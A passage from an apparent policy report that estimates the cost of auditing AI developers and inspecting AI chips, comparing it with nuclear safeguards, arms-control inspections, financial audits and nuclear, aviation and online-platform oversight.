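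The Chamber has a stronger case for small companies. AB 1405 has no revenue threshold for the companies being audited, so its rules would apply to any audit that California law required of a small business. A separate proposed bill, AB 1018, would require audits of software used to make important decisions about people. A company that spent $1 million building such a tool could have to spend another $500,000 on an audit. Simpler products should need cheaper audits, which is why Protofect suggested different tiers of audit.

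A revenue threshold protects small companies but also exempts some powerful models. A well-funded startup could spend $139 million of its investors' money on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before it had any customers. It would not have to pay for the audit Illinois requires until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, even though it could easily afford one.

Other objections to mandatory audits concerned the lack of accepted standards, which also raises the price. If a team of five spends two of its six weeks working out what to check and how, that time costs $120,000. NTIA described a proposal for a board to develop shared standards, which could save much of that money on each audit.

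Another suggestion was to build on companies' existing internal checks. If a developer's existing records halved the 60 days its staff spend on our Illinois audit, the developer would save $108,000 (our calculation). The auditor would still have to check whether the records were accurate.

Some commenters wanted to limit auditors to specific questions instead of giving them all the underlying data. This could reduce the cost of protecting secrets, but it would make the audit less likely to find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

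## How does the cost compare with nuclear, chemical and missile inspections?

We estimate that international nuclear inspections cost between $154 million and $251 million a year. An inspectorate for AI chips with the same cost per inspector would cost $235 million to $384 million. If its inspectors spent as few days on site as nuclear inspectors do, it could cost up to $1.5 billion. These figures exclude what the inspected sites lose when work stops, which may be the larger expense.

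### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all but a few countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the layout of the buildings with the plans, and leave cameras and seals behind.

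In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field inspections, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The inspections took place at more than 1,400 sites, as elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports. In 2023, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days on site, according to NEI Magazine.

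We do not have a current safeguards budget, so we start from the estimate in Krass (1996), *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, of about $70 million a year in the mid-1990s, when the agency covered 858 sites. That is $154 million in today's dollars. Here and below, we multiply sums from around 1990 by 2.5 and sums from the mid-1990s by 2.2, which is roughly how much American consumer prices have risen since then. If spending had also grown with the number of sites, it would now be $251 million. All the amounts in the table are our calculations.

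| In today's dollars | 1994 | Now, if spending rose only with prices | Now, if it also rose with the number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $154 million | $154 million | $251 million |
| Cost per site | $179,000 | $110,000 | $179,000 |
| Cost per inspection | – | $51,000 | $84,000 |
| Cost per day on site | $16,000 | $11,000 | $18,000 |

The lower cost per inspection, $51,000, is close to the $50,000 we assumed earlier for a visit to a suspected data center. But one additional nuclear inspection would cost much less, because a good part of the budget pays for work at headquarters. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes teams that collect and analyze information about each country, work out how it could make a bomb, and decide which sites to visit and how often.

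The budget also buys a weaker guarantee than one might expect. In 2025, the agency could conclude for only 75 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons program for more than ten years while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. After that, governments agreed on stronger inspection rights, which most countries have accepted. More money would not help where a government refuses access. The EU (2026) says the agency could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium because Iran did not cooperate.

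Tight budgets have also limited inspections. Krass reports that the safeguards budget was flat after inflation from 1984 while the number of sites grew. Between 1990 and 1994, inspection days fell from 11,000 to about 9,500, and the share of facilities where the agency fully met its goals fell from 83 to 68 percent. The agency spent about 60 percent of its safeguards budget in Germany and Japan, which nobody suspected of building a bomb, because it allocated inspections by the amount of nuclear material and could not openly favor some countries over others. A chip inspectorate that picked chips at random would likewise spend most of its budget wherever most of the chips were, even if nobody suspected cheating there.

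The IAEA has since found a partial way around this. It estimates how long a country would take to build a bomb by each possible route, and inspects most intensively where the country could finish within two years. By mid-2025, it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries, almost all of which needed no more inspections than before.

### Missile treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side could inspect the other's declared bases 20 times a year at first and less often later. Each could also station inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile factory. The Congressional Budget Office used this experience to estimate what different kinds of inspection cost the United States. The last column is our conversion.

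| American inspection on Soviet or allied territory | Team | Length | Cost in 1990 | Today's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visit to a base | 10 people | 2–7 days | $22,000–115,000 | $55,000–288,000 |
| Watching missiles being destroyed | 10–15 people | 21 days | $150,000–240,000 | $375,000–600,000 |
| One shift at a factory gate | 30 people | 21 days | $645,000–780,000 | $1.6–2.0 million |

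A factory needed about 15 such shifts a year, so permanent monitoring was by far the most expensive kind of inspection. According to Krass, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, put the American cost of monitoring the gates of the two factories at a combined $12.4 million a year, below the $30 million to $50 million that the Congressional Budget Office had expected. The actual cost was still more than ten times that of a year's visits to bases, and negotiators relied on permanent monitoring less in later treaties.

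Permanent teams at 500 AI data centers would cost nearly $8 billion a year at the actual price of about $15.5 million per factory per year in today's dollars (our calculation). With the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips each, those sites would hold the 50 million H100e that we expect worldwide by the end of 2026. Cameras or network taps would have to do most of the continuous monitoring.

Forecasts for other treaties were also too high. For the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, they ranged from $35 million to $178 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The United States spent $60.2 million in 1992 and $38.5 million in 1993, and by November 1993 it had destroyed all the equipment the treaty required. Countries found cheaper ways to do the work, such as sharing inspection teams. Inspectors recorded the tanks' serial numbers before destruction and checked the pieces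 afterwards, instead of spending weeks watching workers cut the tanks up.

AI inspections might become cheaper in similar ways. But the early missile inspectors used existing military aircraft and knew what a missile looked like, whereas some of the equipment for AI verification has not been invented yet.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

We have no current budgets for the international bodies that monitor chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and no figures for New START, the most recent US-Russian missile treaty, so the next table relies mainly on American figures from the early 1990s. Except in the first row, the amounts are only what the United States paid or expected to pay each year, both to inspect others and to host their inspectors.

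| Agreement | Scale of inspections | Yearly cost in today's dollars | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nearly 3,000 inspections a year, over 1,400 sites | $154–251 million | Our estimate |
| INF missile treaty | 10–20 base visits a year by each side, one factory each | $88–188 million | Forecast |
| START missile treaty | 45–70 visits a year in each country, 4–5 factories each | $250–975 million | Forecast |
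| Conventional forces in Europe | A share of NATO's inspections | $85 million | Actual, 1993 |
| US-Soviet chemical weapons agreement | Still under negotiation | $38–175 million | Forecast |
| Nuclear test treaties | 2–6 large tests a year | $125–250 million | Forecast |

The INF forecast comes to $0.5 million to $1.1 million a year for each of the 164 declared bases, several times the cost of inspecting a nuclear site. Verifying START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, probably cost less than the table suggests. The final treaty provided for permanent inspectors at only one factory in each country, and Krass lowered the estimate to $50 million to $100 million a year, or $110 million to $220 million in today's dollars.

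The chemical forecast covers only the two superpowers. The Congressional Budget Office expected the broader Chemical Weapons Convention, which now covers many countries, to cost more to verify. An important similarity between that convention and an AI agreement is that its inspectors enter private factories. Krass writes that governments concentrated on getting rid of the weapons and gave little thought to the burden on industry. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that inspecting a factory would cause $100,000 to $5 million in disruption ($250,000 to $12.5 million today). The upper end is more than 40 times its highest estimate for sending a team to a base.

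Monitoring for nuclear tests can be cheap because an explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, whereas an AI training run produces no comparable signal. According to Krass, the American detection network cost between $10 million and $100 million a year and could pick up explosions of one kiloton or less.

The test treaties are also an example of paying too much for precision. In the late 1980s, the United States insisted on measuring large Soviet tests with a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb, which was meant to reduce the uncertainty from 50 to 30 percent. At the forecast cost, each measurement would have been between $42 million and $63 million in today's dollars (our calculation). Krass calls this "verification overkill", because a Soviet planner could not have exploited the larger uncertainty. Very precise checks of training compute would be just as wasteful for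 a declared run far above the threshold.

### What the budgets exclude

Protecting secrets can cost the host more than the inspection costs the inspectors. Before Soviet inspectors arrived at the missile factory in Magna, Utah, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million to keep them from listening in on nearby communications. That is $250 million in today's dollars, roughly 16 times the yearly cost of monitoring one factory. The host also has to provide escorts, and the United States needed 50 to 60 people per shift for the Soviet team of about 30. An AI developer would have similar worries about its models and customer data.

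Intelligence agencies bear another large part of the cost. Krass assumed that arms control took up at most 10 percent of the budgets of the main American satellite and eavesdropping agencies, which came to about $1 billion a year, or $2.2 billion in today's dollars. He considered this roughly equal to the cost of all inspections and other cooperative measures. The 10 percent is a guess, because the agencies have always refused to estimate the share. The Congressional Budget Office argued that the satellites would mostly have collected the same pictures without treaties. An AI agreement could also use existing satellites, but agencies would need new analysts and informers to find hidden chips.

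The cost of research is also easy to overlook. In 1994, American agencies spent about $220 million on verification research for all treaties, three times the IAEA's safeguards budget. One X-ray machine cost about $40 million, including its development. It could distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones without revealing their design.

Inspection budgets leave out some staff. The Pentagon treated the soldiers who served as inspectors as free, and the FBI paid its own agents to watch for spies. The IAEA also receives voluntary help. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission supported its work on inspection methods for individual countries, for example by estimating how fast a secret plant could process enough material for a weapon. The EU says it contributes money and other assistance but does not say how much.

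The nuclear industry's lost production is probably the largest cost of all. Baker assumes that each facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4 percent of world output, so the loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, that is about $2.4 billion a year, at least nine times our estimate of the IAEA's safeguards budget (our calculation). The loss is smaller if inspectors come when a reactor is already shut down for refueling.

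### Baker's comparison with AI chips

Baker compares nuclear safeguards with a possible inspection system for AI chips on three measures, but gives no dollar total and calls his approximations "extremely rough". He counts any cost less than ten times the nuclear one as "roughly similar", which is a loose standard.

| Measure | Nuclear safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to inspect | 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centers |
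| Items examined each year | About 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 chips |
| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The 165,000 nuclear items consist of 25,000 seals and 140,000 objects such as fuel rods and containers. The 140,000 figure is based on the assumption that inspectors visit 80 percent of 700 facilities and examine 250 objects at each.

To find the number of chips, Baker uses a simpler version of Shavit's sampling equation:

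chips to examine per year = F · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M / N)

- F is the number of times a year the verifier repeats the check.
- p is the detection probability.
- M is the number of chips a violation requires.
- N is the number of chips in the world that a violator could use.

In Baker's more demanding case, a violation requires 10,000 of the world's 2.5 billion chips for a year, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching it with one round of checks. M / N is then 0.000004. Dividing the natural logarithm of 0.1 (−2.303) by that of 0.999996 (almost exactly −0.000004) gives about 576,000 chips to check, which Baker rounds to 580,000. If the violation requires 100,000 chips, the number to check falls to 58,000.

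For the third measure, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. With 10,000 violating chips, inspectors have to examine 0.023 percent of all chips, however many there are. The loss is therefore 0.023 percent × 100/365, or about 0.006 percent of all AI computing. He then assumes that AI chips produce all world output, which greatly overstates the loss.

### The comparison with current numbers

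The IAEA's 3,000 yearly inspections would be enough to visit every data center above 10 megawatts at least twice, since the 2023 survey we used earlier found between 335 and 1,325 of them. But the survey's upper estimate for data centers above one megawatt was 30,000, and visiting all of those once a year would cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion at the IAEA's cost per inspection (our calculation). How many sites inspectors would need to visit depends on whether developers can train a large model across many small data centers. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they can, with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals would still work in that case.

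The number of chips to examine depends mostly on the size of the forbidden training run. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. We applied Baker's formula to 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Run to catch (FLOP) | Chips to examine per year | Compared with 165,000 nuclear items |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,440,000 | 8.7 times as many |
| 10²⁵ | 144,000 | 0.9 times as many |
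| 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 11,500 | 0.07 times as many |

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilization, Shavit's equation gives almost the same result, about 153,000 chips. The number is slightly higher because some chips would not have saved a snapshot in time. In Baker's formula, the verifier has a whole year to find the violation. Inspectors would have to examine 12 times as many chips to have the same chance of catching a year-long run in any given month.

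Baker meant his 2.5 billion chips to be a very high number, but the world's stock will reach about 2.3 billion H100e by the end of 2030 if it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. By our calculation, which assumes that chips get no faster, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then require examining 6.6 million chips a year, 40 times as many items as nuclear inspectors examine now. Faster chips would reduce the number of physical inspections, since each inspection would cover more computing power.

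Larger training runs would be easier to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a projection that the largest run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips. Easier detection would make inspections cheaper only if governments also raised the compute threshold.

Baker's estimate of interruptions is the most outdated. His assumption of 100 chips was cautious when a server held eight, but Nvidia's planned racks hold 576, and disconnecting a few machines can halt a whole training run. The table shows our calculations of the cost of examining 11,500 chips a year under different assumptions, at $2 per chip-hour.

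| What stops when inspectors examine a chip | Value of lost computing | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips for a day (Baker) | $55 million | 0.00005% |
| A 576-chip rack for a day | $318 million | 0.0003% |
| A 100,000-chip run for an hour | $2.3 billion | 0.002% |
| A 100,000-chip run for a day | $55 billion | 0.05% |

If each inspection halts a large run for an hour, the loss is about the same as Baker's estimate for nuclear plants. If restarting takes a day, the loss is more than 20 times as high, which no industry would accept. Inspecting for the smaller run of 10²⁵ FLOP would multiply every amount in the table by about 12.5.

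Better timing would avoid most of this. If 500 data centers each hold 100,000 chips, inspectors have to examine only 23 chips per site each year, which they could do during one planned stop. Even if each site closed for a whole day just for the inspection, the worldwide loss would be $2.4 billion. Inspectors could also pick a chip at random and wait for a hardware fault to interrupt the run, which usually happens within an hour in a cluster of that size. The owner would know which chip they had picked, so the inspectors would have to seal or watch the server while they waited.

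### The price of a chip inspectorate

Our earlier estimate for a chip inspectorate assumed $300,000 per inspector. The IAEA spends more per inspector because its budget also pays for analysts, laboratories and equipment. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors was slightly below the IAEA's total, so we assume the agency has 250. It would then spend between $616,000 and $1 million a year per inspector, and each inspector would average 56 days a year on site.

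The usual estimates assume that chip inspectors can spend too much of the year on site. An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year at four or five a day has to be on site for about 220 days, almost every working day. Nuclear inspectors also have to travel, prepare, write reports and take leave. If chip inspectors spent only 56 days on site, as nuclear inspectors do, they would check about 255 chips each, and the inspectorate would need almost four times as many people.

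The table applies these costs to the 382,000 inspections we calculated earlier for catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 50 million H100e. We use 382,000 instead of the 144,000 above because training with 8-bit numbers would about double the lower number. We calculated all the amounts ourselves.

| Basis | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Our earlier assumption of $300,000 per inspector | 382 | $115 million |
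| IAEA cost per inspector, 220 days on site | 382 | $235–384 million |
| IAEA cost per inspector, 56 days on site | About 1,500 | $0.9–1.5 billion |

We think the middle row is reasonable if owners bring servers to a few inspection centers, so that staff do not have to travel. The last row is more realistic if inspectors have to visit data centers around the world, although it probably overstates headquarters costs, which would not need to grow in proportion to the number of inspectors. That row works out to $2,400 to $3,900 per chip inspected, about a tenth of the price of an H100.

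The number of chips an inspector can check in a day affects the cost more than salaries do. At 20 chips a day, the inspectors in the last row would cost only $210 million to $343 million. Inspectors might reach that rate if they only had to read serial numbers and stored records, but a thorough search for tampering would take much longer. The practice inspections that Shavit recommends could show what rate is realistic. At the IAEA's cost per day on site, ten teams of three could practice for ten working days for $3.3 million to $5.4 million.

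Relative to the size of the industry, the middle estimate is close to what the world spends on nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's inspections cost between 0.03 and 0.05 percent of nuclear energy sales. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing time of 50 million H100e is worth $876 billion a year. The chip inspectorate would cost between 0.03 and 0.04 percent of that in the middle estimate and 0.17 percent in the highest. The chip estimates exclude idle chips, monitoring equipment, the trusted cluster and the search for hidden data centers.

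### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium and plutonium by their radiation, and samples can reveal a false declaration. In North Korea, the IAEA's analysis of plutonium samples from its first inspections pointed to discrepancies in the government's declaration. A chip, by contrast, looks the same whether it has been training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Harack and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, since one state has no reliable way to observe another's computations from outside. AI inspectors therefore have to rely on stored records.

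Counting chips should be easier than counting nuclear material. A large nuclear plant may hold a hundred tonnes of powder, pellets, rods and scrap, and Baker cites an IAEA description of inventories that take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. Chips remain separate items with serial numbers. They also come from fewer suppliers. According to Belfield, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

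Nuclear technology also changes slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. In the early 1990s, the number of facilities under safeguards grew by about ten a year, or roughly 2 percent. The IAEA inspected more than 1,300 sites in 2024 and more than 1,400 a year later. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Suppose better algorithms halve that compute each year, governments halve the compute threshold to match, and the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. The number of inspections would then have to grow by a factor of 5.2 a year, and a staff of 382 inspectors would have to grow to about 2,000 after one year and more than 10,000 after two (our calculation). An inspectorate could not hire that fast, so it would have to automate much of the work or accept a lower chance of detection.

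AI training also leaves less time to respond to a violation. The IAEA classes a route to a bomb as short if a country could complete it within two years. A developer can finish a large training run in 90 days and copy the resulting model within hours. Inspectors who find the evidence six months later can still prove a violation, but they can't lock the model away as they could a store of plutonium.

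The Congressional Budget Office expected the arms treaties of 1990 to save the United States at least $9 billion a year in defense spending, compared with recurring compliance and inspection costs of at most $0.7 billion. Limits on AI training would save developers the cost of the largest runs, but developers make those runs because they expect to earn more than they spend. Baker thinks states are probably less willing to accept expensive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, although this could change if they come to see AI as a more urgent threat.

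## How does the cost compare with audits of companies in other industries?

An AI developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would pay between $0 and about $380 million a year at the rates other industries pay for audits and oversight. The $3.2 million we estimated for an AAL-2 audit is near the bottom of that range. The rates vary so much mainly because the fees cover different things, so we also compare the hours of work they pay for.

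### Company accounts

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to publish yearly accounts and pay an outside accounting firm to check them. Shareholders often vote on the choice of auditor. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, asked its shareholders to ratify Ernst & Young as its auditor for 2026.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under the act, managers must assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the procedures the company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must also judge the managers' assessment. The Illinois AI audit covers internal controls too, so Sarbanes-Oxley is probably the most useful comparison.

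The only figures we found for audit fees as a share of revenue are about 20 years old. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that companies worth more than $1 billion paid a median of 0.13 percent of revenue in audit fees, while companies worth $75 million or less paid 1.14 percent.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from having an auditor check their internal controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. The sample does not represent all companies, and auditors rarely bill this check separately, so the increase is only a rough measure of what the check costs.

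For some companies the check costs much more. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, said his company had spent $11 million complying with this part of the law, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Its auditor's fees had risen 24 percent in one year.

A company also spends money on its own staff, technology and travel. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.0 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance. Those with revenue of more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. These sums may leave out some of the time staff spend answering auditors and finding documents.

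An older survey suggests that companies' own expenses made up slightly more than half of the total cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley internal controls rules, with auditors' fees making up the rest. In our AAL-2 estimate, the developer's share is only 39 percent. If the developer's costs instead equaled the verifier's, the total would rise from $3.2 million to $3.9 million (our calculation). This comparison may exaggerate how much we underestimate the developer's costs, because Sarbanes-Oxley costs include creating and maintaining the controls, whereas our estimate covers only the audit.

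### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors throughout their working lives. By law, it has to recover nearly all of its budget, except for certain activities, from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for inspections and licensing work and covers the rest with a yearly fee.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the yearly fee at $5.55 million for each of 95 operating reactors, plus $325,000 per reactor for spent fuel and decommissioning. Including hourly charges, the NRC budgets about $7.2 million per reactor, or $7.5 million with the spent fuel fee (our calculation).

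To express this as a share of revenue, we assume a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. Its revenue is about $394 million a year. The yearly fees equal 1.5 percent of that, and all charges together equal 1.9 percent. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the shares would be half as large.

These fees pay for much more than inspections. The NRC's budget for reactors also covers research on steam generators, computer models and part of the cost of moving to new offices. The hourly charges come to at most $1.7 million per reactor, and companies applying for approval of new designs pay some of that.

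Each reactor's yearly fee depends on how many reactors share the total cost. If ten of the 95 closed and the NRC still needed the same total, the fee would rise from $5.55 million to $6.2 million. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge. If six developers split the $28.0 million requested for CAISI, each would owe $4.7 million a year (our calculation).

A shrinking staff can also raise hourly rates. The NRC increased its rate from $318 to $337 in 2026, even though the budget behind the rate fell by 3.3 percent. It had lost about 121 employees whose hours count toward the rate, so it had to spread its overheads over fewer hours. Only $154 of the $337 pays for the salaries and benefits of the people who do the work. Companies that apply to build advanced reactors pay that $154, and the government covers the rest.

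### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the design of a new aircraft, the factory that builds it and the airlines that fly it. It uses its own inspectors but also delegates some checks to approved people and organizations, including manufacturers. Most of the FAA's funding comes from taxes, including those on air tickets. We found no certification fee for a specific aircraft, so we estimate the cost from the number of staff.

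*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 1,800 full-time FAA employees do audit work, assuming that departments divide their staff equally among their duties. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the total is $456 million. That is about 0.7 percent of the $63 billion in yearly revenue that the paper attributes to the American commercial aircraft industry (our calculation).

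This estimate excludes the manufacturer's own expenses, which include building and flying test aircraft and paying the engineers who prepare the evidence. Certifying an aircraft therefore costs more than the estimated 0.7 percent, and the public pays only part of that cost.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, to assess and reduce risks like the spread of illegal content. Once a year, each platform has to pay an independent auditor to check whether it complies. We found no published prices for these audits.

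The European Commission also supervises the platforms and charges them a yearly fee for this. Insurance Journal (2025) puts the fee for Meta and TikTok at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, the profit left after all expenses. That rate is the legal maximum, and the fee also depends on each service's average number of monthly users. For a platform that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, a fee at that rate equals 0.01 percent of revenue.

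A platform that makes a loss can therefore owe nothing, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok argued in court that this made profitable companies bear a disproportionate share of the cost while loss-making rivals paid nothing, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. The same rule would benefit AI developers that bring in billions in revenue but spend even more on chips.

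In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It temporarily kept the decisions in effect (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025), so the companies got no money back. The Commission had 12 months to revise its method, and the formula may have changed since.

When Meta and TikTok challenged their DSA fees, the court found fault with the European Commission's procedure but did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside data to count users (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). A fee based on training compute would invite similar lawsuits, because developers and auditors can disagree by a factor of ten about how much compute to count, as we saw earlier.

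### The same rates for an AI developer

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI often describe their revenue as an annualized run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than the revenue it has booked over the past year. If monthly revenue triples steadily over 12 months, booked revenue for the year is about 61 percent of the final run rate. At a run rate of $20 billion, that would be about $12 billion (our calculation).

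The table applies each rate to $20 billion of booked revenue, a round number that does not represent a particular company. At $60 billion, every amount except our AAL-2 estimate would triple.

| Rate | Share of revenue | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Platform supervision fee, company makes a loss | 0% | $0 |
| Platform supervision fee, 20% profit margin | Up to 0.01% | Up to $2 million |
| AAL-2 audit (our estimate) | 0.016% | $3.2 million |
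| Financial audit, rate for large companies | 0.13% | $26 million |
| Aircraft oversight, public cost only | 0.7% | $145 million |
| Financial audit, rate for small companies | 1.14% | $228 million |
| Nuclear reactor oversight | 1.9% | $381 million |

We would not use the top of this range to set an AI audit budget. Small companies pay a high rate because every audit has some fixed costs, which are a small share of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Even the median of 0.13 percent is probably too high for our developer, since many of the companies used to calculate it were much smaller.

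Hours of work give a more stable comparison. An audit committee member told GAO that the auditor of one unnamed company spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The next table divides the fee by those hours, although the fee may have covered other work too. The table's reactor figure is an upper estimate, because the hourly charges also include contractors and new designs.

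| Audit | Eight-hour days | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed listed company, 2012 | 375 | $300 |
| Unnamed listed company, 2024 | 1,000 | $375 |
| One American reactor, 2026 | Up to 620 | $337 |
| AI developer, AAL-1 | 150 | $300 |
| AI developer, AAL-2 | 500 | $300 |

Our hourly price looks reasonable, if slightly low. The NRC charges 2.2 times what it pays in salaries and benefits. At that ratio, an AI auditor who earns $350,000 would cost about $3,500 a day instead of $2,400, and the AAL-2 total would rise by roughly $540,000 (our calculation).

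The number of days for AAL-2 looks low. An auditor spent twice as long on the controls of one listed company, even though that work had established methods and standards. A developer that trains the most advanced AI models may not be simpler to check.

### Why governments do some audits themselves

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit systems, eight American and one European, to find out when public bodies do the work and when they leave it to private firms. They divided each audit into three steps: developing the rules and methods, collecting evidence, and judging it. They rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors, including the potential harm to outsiders, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information.

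| What the audit covers | Average rating | Steps public bodies take part in | Public audit staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 3 | 36 |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | 3 | 1,822 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 3 | 1,207 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | 3 | 50 |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | 1.9 | 2 | 19 or more |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | 1 | 11 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 1 | 30 |
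| Company accounts | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | 1 | 8 |

Public bodies do more of the auditing where the ratings are higher. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. An auditor that the company chooses may be lenient to get hired again. This matters most when checks are costly and no standard procedure exists, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the audit was thorough. Public bodies can also obtain security clearances and legal rights to see sensitive information. Private firms can expand more quickly, which is an advantage when there are thousands of routine audits, as with radio devices.

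The pattern is plausible, but nine cases are too few to prove the explanation. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the systems work. They could not get data on the average cost of an audit in each industry, so they rated the cost of checking by how invasive the tests are. They estimated public concern about an industry from the number of Google News results.

AI's average rating falls between 1.7 and 2.9, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information. Private firms could check governance, security and simple benchmark results under public supervision. Testing by government bodies such as CAISI, and the private audits that Illinois requires, already fit this division fairly well.

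### How many public auditors AI might need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. At the $250,000 per person we assumed for the FAA, 300 employees would cost $75 million a year, about 2.7 times the $28.0 million requested for CAISI (our calculation).

One estimate scales the staff in other industries to the revenue of the American generative AI industry, which was $25 billion in 2024. The result is 600 to 900 people at the aviation ratio, 100 to 200 at the medical device ratio, and 1,250 to 2,000 at the nuclear cybersecurity ratio.

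The nuclear figure is misleadingly high because it compares 36 employees with the small market for nuclear plant cybersecurity. If we compare them instead with the electricity revenue of all 95 reactors, about $37 billion on our assumptions, the same method gives 24 people for AI. The figure for company accounts is too low because it counts two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission but leaves out the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created to inspect accounting firms.

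An estimate scaled by revenue also grows with sales, even if the number of developers and models stays the same. At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio would call for about 2,900 public auditors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

They also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work it takes to audit one model. If the risks prove high, each of four demanding kinds of test could need 10 to 100 people for a month. The four kinds are expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, tests with special tools or access to the model's internals, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society.

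All four together would take 40 to 400 person-months, which we calculate would cost $1.8 million to $17.6 million at our day rate. The upper figure, for only one model, is more than five times the price of our whole AAL-2 audit. The specialists stressed how uncertain such estimates are, especially for new kinds of risk.

### Settled standards and first-year prices

Financial auditors can rely on a large trained profession and on rules that change slowly. The PCAOB's standard for auditing internal controls dates from 2007. An AI auditor may have to invent a test before using it, and only a few companies share the cost. Suppose methods that last five years cost $50 million to develop. Six developers audited once a year would each pay $1.7 million per audit, while 4,000 listed companies would each pay $2,500 (our calculation).

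The early years of Sarbanes-Oxley may therefore be a better guide than today's fees. GAO cites a study of companies that first became subject to the auditor's check between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50 percent in the year they became subject to it, compared with about 8 percent at companies already subject to it. A 50 percent increase would raise the verifier's share of our AAL-2 audit from $1.94 million to about $2.9 million.

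Costs later fell for companies of all sizes, as managers learned to run their controls and auditors became more efficient. AI audits may not become cheaper as quickly, because a developer may replace its main model several times in one year, while a company's accounting system can stay much the same for years.

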